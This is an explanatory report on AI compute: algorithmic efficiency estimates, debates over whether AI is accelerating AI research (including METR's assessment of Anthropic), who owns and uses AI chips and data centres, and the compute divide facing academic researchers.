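Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. The 2022 formula shows how it can improve without new hardware. According to the 2020 paper, developers with more compute should spend most of it on bigger models. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens of text. Its training took about 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, and the 2022 formula predicts a loss of 1.993 for it. With 20 tokens per weight, a developer could reach the same loss with about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Changing the balance between weights and text would thus cut the compute by a factor of about 3.4.

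That factor is quite uncertain. When Epoch AI researchers refitted the formula to the same experiments in 2024, they got different constants, which give a saving of only about twofold.

Estimates for the whole field have the same weakness. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts models that took different tests on one numerical scale, then compares the compute used to train models of equal ability. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improved about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP a year later. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives about a 30-fold annual increase in "effective compute", with algorithms contributing slightly more than half of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

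Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change such estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gains may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

Some efficiency gains also appear only when compute grows. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might save 10% of the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP but three quarters of it in a run of 10^25. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, the efficiency gain seems to be about 3.3-fold. The company could also use the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods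 would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold, and the rest came from using the new methods with more compute. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks the correction is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time.

In his December 2026 post, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 FLOP to train, and he thinks outsiders have usually guessed too high. If they have, published estimates of recent algorithmic progress are probably too low, because they assume each new model used more compute than it did. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who worked with Kaplan on the 2020 paper, made the same points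 on the same day, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Both men know the private numbers, which outsiders would need to check their claims. Kaplan's post also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### Whether ideas or experiments limit progress

Compute can be the most important resource for AI research even when better algorithms drive most of the progress, if researchers need compute to find those algorithms. How much they need it is disputed. Some think laboratories have plenty of ideas and too few chips to test them on, while others think skilled people can do much more with the chips they have.

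Researchers need experiments because they cannot tell by reasoning alone whether a change will help a model with a trillion weights. A change that looks useless in a small test may help in a large one, so some tests must be large. Companies put most of their research compute into experiments, which suggests that they share this view. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes companies with little compute as badly disadvantaged, partly because they find it harder to run experiments. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

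On the other hand, good researchers waste fewer experiments because they choose better ones, stop failing runs early and find mistakes in the code before the job starts. They can also get more out of the same chips. Engineers sped up the European consortium's training run on JUPITER more than tenfold by rewriting software.

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes one for AI research. (Redwood is an AI safety organisation, and Mythos is an Anthropic model.) Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, assumes that

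software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Compute here means the computing power used for experiments, and labour is measured by how fast staff work. Quadrupling labour means that all of a company's staff think, write, code and hold meetings four times as fast. Hiring four times as many people would help much less. Quadrupling labour with the same compute multiplies progress by 4^0.55, or about 2.1. Quadrupling compute with the same labour multiplies it by about 1.9, and quadrupling both multiplies it by four.

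AI progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of it to algorithms and one third to the growth of training compute. If fourfold labour makes algorithmic progress 2.14 times as fast, AI progress as a whole would be 2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast. Doubling the overall pace would take about 5.3 times the labour. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents for labour and compute. With 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, which he finds somewhat plausible, fourfold labour makes algorithmic progress 2.6 times as fast. With the two exponents swapped, it makes it 1.5 times as fast.

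In the model at the other extreme, labour and computing power cannot replace each other at all, so progress depends only on whichever is scarcer. If a laboratory already has just enough people to keep its chips busy with useful experiments, quadrupling its labour does not speed up progress.

A single formula covers both cases and everything between them:

progress = (0.55 × labour^ρ + 0.45 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

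The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. At σ = 0 they cannot, and as σ approaches 1 the formula becomes Greenblatt's. The table gives progress relative to today's pace when labour increases and compute stays the same.

| σ | 4 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 35 |

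The last three rows are fairly close at fourfold labour, so it is hard to tell from experience with modest help from AI which one is right. They are far apart at a hundredfold, which AI systems might one day supply. At σ = 0.5, progress never exceeds 2.2 times today's pace however much labour a company adds, while at σ = 2 it rises steeply. Greenblatt trusts his formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold.

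Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Compute became cheaper relative to researchers' salaries over this period, so a strong shift towards compute would suggest that the two are good substitutes. The first version of the analysis gave a σ of 2.58, which implies that they are. The second version measured compute by how many experiments a company could run at the scale of the largest current models. This number rose far less than raw compute because those models had grown so much, and σ came out at −0.10, in effect zero.

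The two estimates imply opposite conclusions about whether AI researchers could speed up progress with a fixed stock of chips. Which is right depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, and that is unclear from the data. The sample is also small, covering four companies over ten years, and much of the staff and compute data the economists needed is private.

### METR's study of Anthropic

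The most direct evidence so far comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its researchers examined Anthropic's internal records to find out whether the company's progress had sped up and how much of any speed-up came from using AI for research. They published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

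Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcounts, the amount of code staff produced and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

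METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Its main measurement was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had climbed this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The documentation for Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's released models, included an estimate of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

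METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration in AI progress. Its very uncertain best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly worked as an assistant and rarely did important research on its own, though they expected that to change. METR found no shortage of algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study.

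Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes McCandlish, who acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a road map" for going faster. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. It was free to publish its overall conclusions, which are the considered judgement of outsiders who saw the data, but there is much less public evidence for them than a normal scientific paper would provide.

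The benchmark index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration.

### How much faster the researchers became

If AI really doubled the pace, its effect on individual researchers must have been much larger. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Larger training runs supply part of the progress, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, each has an exponent of 0.5, and labour must rise by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones,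 so keeping up the faster pace takes ever more labour. Cotra's rough guess for October 2026 is a tenfold increase.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these estimates very weak evidence because staff gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

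Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, made a more cautious estimate a few months earlier. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI did not help with the other half. He gave code and other work an exponent of 0.5 each, so output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The result hardly changes if coding and other work are assumed to be easier or harder to substitute for each other. The estimate falls if AI writes longer code for the same job. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, programmers added about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to around two. Kwa's final guess was 2.5, and he noted that colleagues at METR disagreed with him.

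With Kwa's 2.8, Greenblatt's formula gives 1.77 times the software progress, much less than a doubling of overall progress would require. Either AI helped far more with the rest of the research than Kwa assumed, or inputs other than labour had also grown.

### The replies to METR

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that experiment compute grew too. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but this does not show how many chips Anthropic gave to experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, they produce more ideas that need testing, so the company has a strong incentive to expand experiment compute in proportion. If labour and experiment compute grow by the same factor, Greenblatt's formula attributes 55% of the resulting gain to labour and 45% to compute. Applying this split to the 80%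 that METR credits to AI gives 44% for AI itself and 36% for extra compute.

The argument would also explain why the labour estimates disagree. On Greenblatt's assumptions, overall progress doubles if algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. To achieve that, a company needs 5.3 times the labour if compute stays fixed. If compute rises in proportion to labour, it needs only 2.5 times the labour, which is close to Kwa's estimate.

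Karthik Tadepalli, however, infers the growth in experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than observing it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute has risen about fourfold a year since 2023, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but the earlier trend already included steady growth, so that growth cannot explain a change in the trend. The argument requires experiment compute to have grown faster than before, perhaps by taking chips from other uses, and the public evidence does not show whether it did. It also assumes that Anthropic could get the extra chips without paying much more for them.

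Part of the disagreement is about how to assign credit. If the additional experiments became worth running only because AI could write the code for them, METR could reasonably credit AI with the results. Tadepalli's division is more useful for predicting what would happen if Anthropic could not get more chips.

Another objection is that AI assistance may not have caused the change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index had already begun rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning and "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this speedup was essentially OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models show nothing similar until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly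 doubled. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain the first speedup, and Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year and a half later.

This is compatible with METR's own finding that other causes played a large role in late 2025. The dispute is over why the faster pace has continued, and the passages Anthropic redacted include METR's reasons for crediting AI. One test of the rival explanation would be whether Anthropic's pace rises again, as would be expected if AI's help compounds, or stays at its new level, as OpenAI's did after 2024.

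By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 no significant speed-up in its own progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment. Seven weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

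Both accounts could be true. AI could be contributing a great deal at Google while the index rises no faster than before, if AI's help only offsets the increased difficulty of finding ideas.

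## Who owns and uses AI computing power

SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, owns the chips in Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. In May 2026 its competitor Anthropic agreed to rent all of them, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). The site's 276,000 H100-equivalents are therefore assigned to SpaceXAI when computing power is counted by owner, to Anthropic when it is counted by user, and to the United States when it is counted by location. Figures for "the world's AI compute" can use any of these three methods.

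### Owners

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the AI computing power it tracks at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most, about a quarter of the world's total, and Epoch AI attributes Google's lead to the TPUs the company designs for itself.

No public register of chip owners exists, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer has sold and then divides them among buyers. NVIDIA's chips are the hardest to divide, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. NVIDIA says that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue but does not publish each one's share. Epoch AI uses analysts' reports and the companies' capital spending to estimate Microsoft's share in 2025 at about 21%, Meta's at 13%, and Amazon's and Google's at 9% each.

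The rest of the market is less clear. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, businesses that buy their own chips, and national laboratories. Government-backed projects outside the United States made up about 15% of NVIDIA's AI sales in 2025, but companies seem to own most of them. The headline figures leave out chips smuggled into China but include chips still in boxes, because Epoch AI counts a chip when its seller books the revenue. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running.

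### The public sector's falling share

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that public bodies, such as governments and universities, owned about 60% of the performance of known AI supercomputers in 2019 but between 15% and 20% in early 2025. By then, companies owned about 80%, and the small remainder had mixed ownership.

The researchers found about 500 machines by searching company announcements, TOP500 entries and records of well-known AI models. To qualify, a machine needed at least 1% of the performance of the fastest AI supercomputer at the time it opened. They estimate that these machines make up only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. One missing machine could change a single company's share a lot, so they did not publish company shares. The shift from public to private is much larger than such errors. Governments disclose more about their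 machines than companies do, so the true public share is probably lower than in this dataset.

Public computing capacity has grown more slowly than company capacity. Epoch AI estimates that public capacity increased 1.8-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for companies. At those rates, public capacity would grow 34-fold in six years and company capacity nearly 390-fold. In 2019 the largest machines, such as Summit at Oak Ridge, were built for science. Once companies could sell access to AI models, they had a commercial reason to build bigger ones. Pilz and colleagues found that by March 2025 El Capitan, the largest known public machine, had 22% of the AI performance of xAI's Colossus 1. Universities and governments can rent chips that companies own, so their share of use may differ from their share of ownership.

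### Users

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much computing power five frontier developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025:

| Developer | Best estimate, H100e | 90% range, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
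| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The range for SpaceXAI is narrow because most of its chips were in two sites that outsiders can study. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are wide because their parent companies also use chips for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers, and do not publish how they divide the chips among these uses.

Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time, as electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this to chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases matched NVIDIA's sales in each period. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table. The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Epoch AI starts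 from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI is a competitor with reasons to distort that figure. The figure is about three quarters of OpenAI's own capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less per chip.

The five estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the total if 16 million were running and about half if 12 million were. A large part of the world's AI hardware was therefore used for other work, such as choosing posts and advertisements, generating images or running smaller companies' models.

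These estimates end in December 2025, but data on individual sites suggest how much has changed since. Anthropic is the main user of New Carlisle in Indiana (818,000 H100e in October 2026) and the sole user of Colossus 1. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists another 293,000 at Lake Mariner, which is also associated with Anthropic. If Anthropic is the sole user of all three sites, it has about 1.4 million H100e there, more than its estimated total ten months earlier, excluding its share of Colossus 2 and anything it rents elsewhere. OpenAI's Abilene site in Texas grew from about 250,000 to just over a million in the same period. In May, Epoch AI cited forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

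### Why OpenAI and Anthropic rent

These two companies rent nearly all their chips, probably mainly because of the cost. New Carlisle has cost an estimated $39.3 billion so far, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026), while Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.5 billion. Renting lets a young company pay as its sales grow. The owner also takes on the risk that the chips go out of date, and usually already has land, grid connections and chip orders.

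Renting can cost more in the long run. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 an hour per H100-equivalent in 2024, or $17,000 a year. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the capital cost of that site at $35.8 billion in August for 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or about $32,000 each, which is about two years of rent. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of owning, because an owner also pays for electricity and staff and because newer chips cost less per operation. Still, both companies are reportedly interested in owning hardware, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

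### Where the largest sites are

The table shows the five largest AI data centres on Epoch AI's list as of 30 November 2026, with Huawei's Horinger site in China for comparison. IT power is the electrical capacity of the computing equipment, excluding cooling.

| Site | Chip owner | Main users | IT power, MW | Thousand H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475 | 1,184 |
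| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818 | 789 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019 | 1,237 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770 | 1,139 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769 | 1,209 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | – | 170 | 81 | 476 |

Earlier in the month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, ranked New Carlisle first with 1,037 megawatts and Colossus 2 second with 946. Colossus 2 already had over a third more computing power, because the sites use different chips. New Carlisle runs on Amazon's Trainium2, which does about two thirds as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100 and needs about 870 watts, including its share of the server and network. NVIDIA's GB200, one of the types in Colossus 2, does two and a half times as much as an H100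 and needs about 2,090 watts. A megawatt therefore supports roughly 750 H100-equivalents of Trainium2 or 1,210 of GB200. Colossus 2 also became first in power at the end of November, when Epoch AI raised its estimate by 300 megawatts.

The order of the top two is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates power from permits, company statements and satellite images of cooling equipment, and says that about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The sites typically draw an average of 60% to 80% of their capacity.

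Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts. In September, when it had 86 sites, it covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. It leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and many with less than 100 megawatts. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, 15 of them in Texas. The largest site outside the United States is DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, with an estimated 473 megawatts in late November.

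Epoch AI groups buildings into a single site, usually within 10 km of each other, whether or not a network joins them. A cluster can span several sites. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that Amazon's Project Rainier, which includes New Carlisle, spreads one company's cluster over three states.

### LineShine and Horinger

LineShine drew about 42 megawatts during its record run, a thirtieth of Colossus 2's power capacity. At the 8-bit speed in Dongarra's report, it would count as about 20,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.4% of Colossus 2's computing power. These comparisons show the difference in scale, but they are an unfair test of quality because LineShine is strongest at simulation.

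Horinger, near Hohhot, is a better guide to China's position because Huawei built it for AI. It has about four times LineShine's power and 8-bit speed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the first land clearing to October 2023 and the opening of the first building to June 2025. Two more buildings had opened by August 2026, and the estimated cost so far is $6.4 billion. Epoch AI's November report put Horinger's computing power at 7% of Colossus 2's, or 5.5% using the later estimate for Colossus 2.

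The Huawei Ascend chips at Horinger provide two fifths as much computing power per megawatt as the chips in Colossus 2. Supply is an even larger problem. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA has 73 times as much of it available in 2026 as Huawei. It expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories produce more, but it also expects NVIDIA's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine.

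Alibaba's data centre in Zhangbei is larger than Horinger, with about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is less than a tenth of the current figure for Colossus 2. Estimates for Chinese sites can change sharply. On 6 November Epoch AI cut its figure for another Huawei site, at Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000 after revising which chips it thought were inside.

### Growth in size, cost and power

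| What grew | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the leading AI supercomputers | 2019 to March 2025 | 9 months |
| Their hardware cost | 2019 to March 2025 | about a year |
| Their power needs | 2019 to March 2025 | about a year |
| Computing power of the largest site | August 2024 to June 2026 | 7 months |
| IT power of the largest site | mid-2024 to September 2026 | 10 months |

The first three rows come from Pilz and colleagues and the last two from Epoch AI. They do not form a continuous series because the older figures measure the 16-bit speed of individual machines, while the newer ones measure the 8-bit speed of whole sites. In both sets, computing power grew faster than electricity use because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

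Pilz and colleagues calculated that if the trends they found continued, the leading machine in June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, the output of about nine nuclear reactors. They expected power to be the hardest requirement to meet. Current plans fall short of the recent pace. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, whereas doubling every ten months from today's record would give more than 4,000 by then. Companies can now build a working site on empty land in under two years, so a larger one could still be ready in time.

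### Why capacity concentrates

Few organisations can pay for machines this large. Summit cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars, less than a hundredth of the cost of Colossus 2. Microsoft's capital spending in 2025 was about $110 billion. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of even the five largest owners would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

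Money also helps companies get electricity. SpaceXAI got Colossus 2 running quickly by installing gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, which a university or small company can rarely do. The largest companies also have an advantage in buying chips. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta each placed orders worth $10 billion or more for one generation of NVIDIA's systems, and Epoch AI assumes that such customers pay less per chip than average. Google and Amazon buy enough chips to make designing their own worthwhile.

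AI companies reserve much of the new computing capacity through long-term contracts before it is built. Revenue from the models they develop with it pays for later contracts. In April 2026, Anthropic signed agreements with Amazon and Google for several more gigawatts, to be delivered over several years. Supply for everyone else was tight, and the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of the year.

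Ownership may become less concentrated. For the quarter ending January 2026, NVIDIA said customers outside its top five had led the growth in its data-centre sales. Epoch AI counts dozens of smaller AI cloud companies, and governments want capacity in their own countries. Purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic would also reduce the five companies' share. A fall in investment might have the opposite effect, because small cloud companies would probably run out of money before Google.

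Use could become more concentrated at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, and both were growing faster than the industry. In its illustration, two companies that start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their own every year, while the world's total triples every year, would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. They could not keep this up for much longer, because they would be using nearly all of the total. For them to keep quadrupling after that, the whole industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

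## Computing power for researchers outside the large companies

The compute divide is the gap in access to computing power that separates large technology companies and a few rich universities from everyone else who does AI research. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) introduced the term. Pilz and colleagues found that the public share of AI supercomputing has fallen, so the gap has probably widened since then.

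Extra chips would not give universities everything that companies have. Companies hold private data, such as records of how millions of customers use a chatbot. They employ engineers who can keep a job running well on thousands of chips, the skill that sped up the training run on JUPITER more than tenfold. Companies can also examine the weights of their own best models, while outsiders can usually only send those models requests, which is not enough to study their inner workings. A researcher who already has a model's weights, however, may lack only the chips to retrain it and find out how some behaviour arose.

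### Evidence for a divide

Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed studied who published 171,394 papers at 57 leading computer science conferences. In 2012 a neural network trained on graphics processors unexpectedly won the ImageNet image-recognition contest, and much of the field switched to deep learning, the method it used. Ahmed and Wahed used conferences outside AI to estimate who would have published at AI conferences without this change. Compared with that estimate, technology firms in the Fortune Global 500 published 44 more papers a year per AI conference, and the world's top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published five fewer.

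The comparison separates the effect of deep learning from general trends in computer science, but not the effect of computing power from the effects of data and talent. Deep learning made those more valuable too, and firms were hiring professors away from universities at the time. The evidence that computing power was the cause comes from an analysis of the papers' vocabulary, which is much more indirect.

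*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examines who made the notable models that were in the top quarter for training compute at the time. Academic laboratories made about 65% of these models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s, and teams with only industry authors made 81% in 2022. The paper excludes models that qualified for the underlying database only because they were widely used, since that criterion favours companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025, of which industry produced 87, collaborations between industry and universities five, and academia alone one.

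Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions about the hardware they could use for *$100K or 100 Days*. Respondents could typically use one to eight accelerators for days at a time. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% said their cluster could not run one job across several nodes. The researchers recruited people by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic chat groups, so the sample may overrepresent those unhappy with their hardware.

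Two larger studies of published papers complicate this picture. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models from eight leading conferences. Only about one in six reported how many accelerators they used. Among those, the median was four, and the figures did not differ significantly between universities and companies. When the researchers checked 140 papers with their authors, 46% had used more accelerators than reported.

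*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers 13,921 papers on language processing. The fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84% to 90% of the reported computing speed but only 27% to 32% of the citations. After adjusting for topic, year and other characteristics, papers with ten times as much hardware ranked 3.5 percentage points higher in citations. The median hardware in 2025 had a peak speed of 1,248 teraflop/s at 16 bits, equal to that of four A100s, the NVIDIA chip that preceded the H100.

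These results cover only published work, so they leave out groups that gave up on a training experiment for lack of chips, and companies publish little about their largest runs. I think it would be too strong to conclude from these studies that there is no divide. A university group can evidently write influential papers with four accelerators, but it has fewer questions to choose from. Besiroglu and colleagues saw academics moving towards models that companies had already trained. At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, the number of papers studying Google's openly released BERT model more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

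### How public machines award time

Public research computers are usually free to use, so their operators ration them through applications. Applicants request node-hours, where one node-hour is the use of one node for one hour. A job that runs on 100 nodes for 50 hours uses 5,000 node-hours. Reviewers judge the science and check whether the team has tested its program and based its request on the results.

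ACCESS, through which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) shares university supercomputers, approves its smallest awards within days based on a one-page abstract, according to Granted AI's *AI Compute Grants in 2026* (2026). It considers the largest requests only twice a year. Proposals due by 31 July 2026 led to awards starting on 1 October. Rules also vary between institutions. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) found 87 academic clusters, of which ten served only particular research groups, twelve required peer review and nine required only a simple request.

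An award of computing time rarely reserves machines for a researcher, so jobs still wait in a queue. In Canada, winners of the national competition for computing time get higher priority, and everyone else uses whatever is left. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) advises people without an award to submit short jobs that need only a few processor cores, because the scheduler can fit them into gaps.

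These rules were developed around simulation, which needs a fairly predictable amount of computing time. A climate scientist can time a few steps of a model and multiply by the number of steps planned. AI researchers often cannot estimate their needs this way, because the result of one experiment determines the next. Delays also matter more in AI research. The median project in Hao and colleagues' survey lasted 123 days, so a three-month wait for an award would add almost three-quarters to that time.

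Many shared machines also stop any job after 48 hours, so researchers must split a 32-day training run into 16 jobs, each starting from the previous job's checkpoint. One academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey reported waits of up to two or three days. If each job waits two days, the run takes 64 days instead of 32. Batch queues are awkward for experiments that need a model running continuously to answer requests from other programs. Evaluations suit these queues better, since researchers can often split them into thousands of short, independent jobs.

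### The main programmes in late 2026

The table uses the programmes' own figures. Most of the figures for the Department of Energy, Europe, Britain and India are from 2025, so current capacity may be higher.

| Programme | Capacity | Who may apply | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, US | About 1,360 chips of the H100 generation and 900 A100s, plus donated services | Researchers and teachers at US universities and non-profits | Awards to about 900 teams since January 2024 |
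| Department of Energy, US | Frontier, about 38,000 accelerators; Aurora, about 64,000 | Researchers from universities, laboratories and companies, through competitions | Both in use; another 110,000 NVIDIA chips announced for Argonne in October 2025 |
| EuroHPC, European Union | JUPITER, about 24,000 accelerators, and smaller machines | European researchers, start-ups and other companies | 19 "AI Factories" selected by October 2025; up to five "gigafactories" planned, with about 100,000 chips each |
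| AI Research Resource, UK | 5,448 NVIDIA chips in Bristol and 1,024 Intel accelerators in Cambridge | UK researchers and small companies | Both in use by mid-2025; the government wants 20 times the capacity by 2030 |
| CalCompute, California | None yet | Not settled | A 2025 state law asks for a plan by 1 January 2027 |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 chips in private data centres | Start-ups, universities, students and public bodies | One start-up, Sarvam, was awarded 4,096 H100s for six months |

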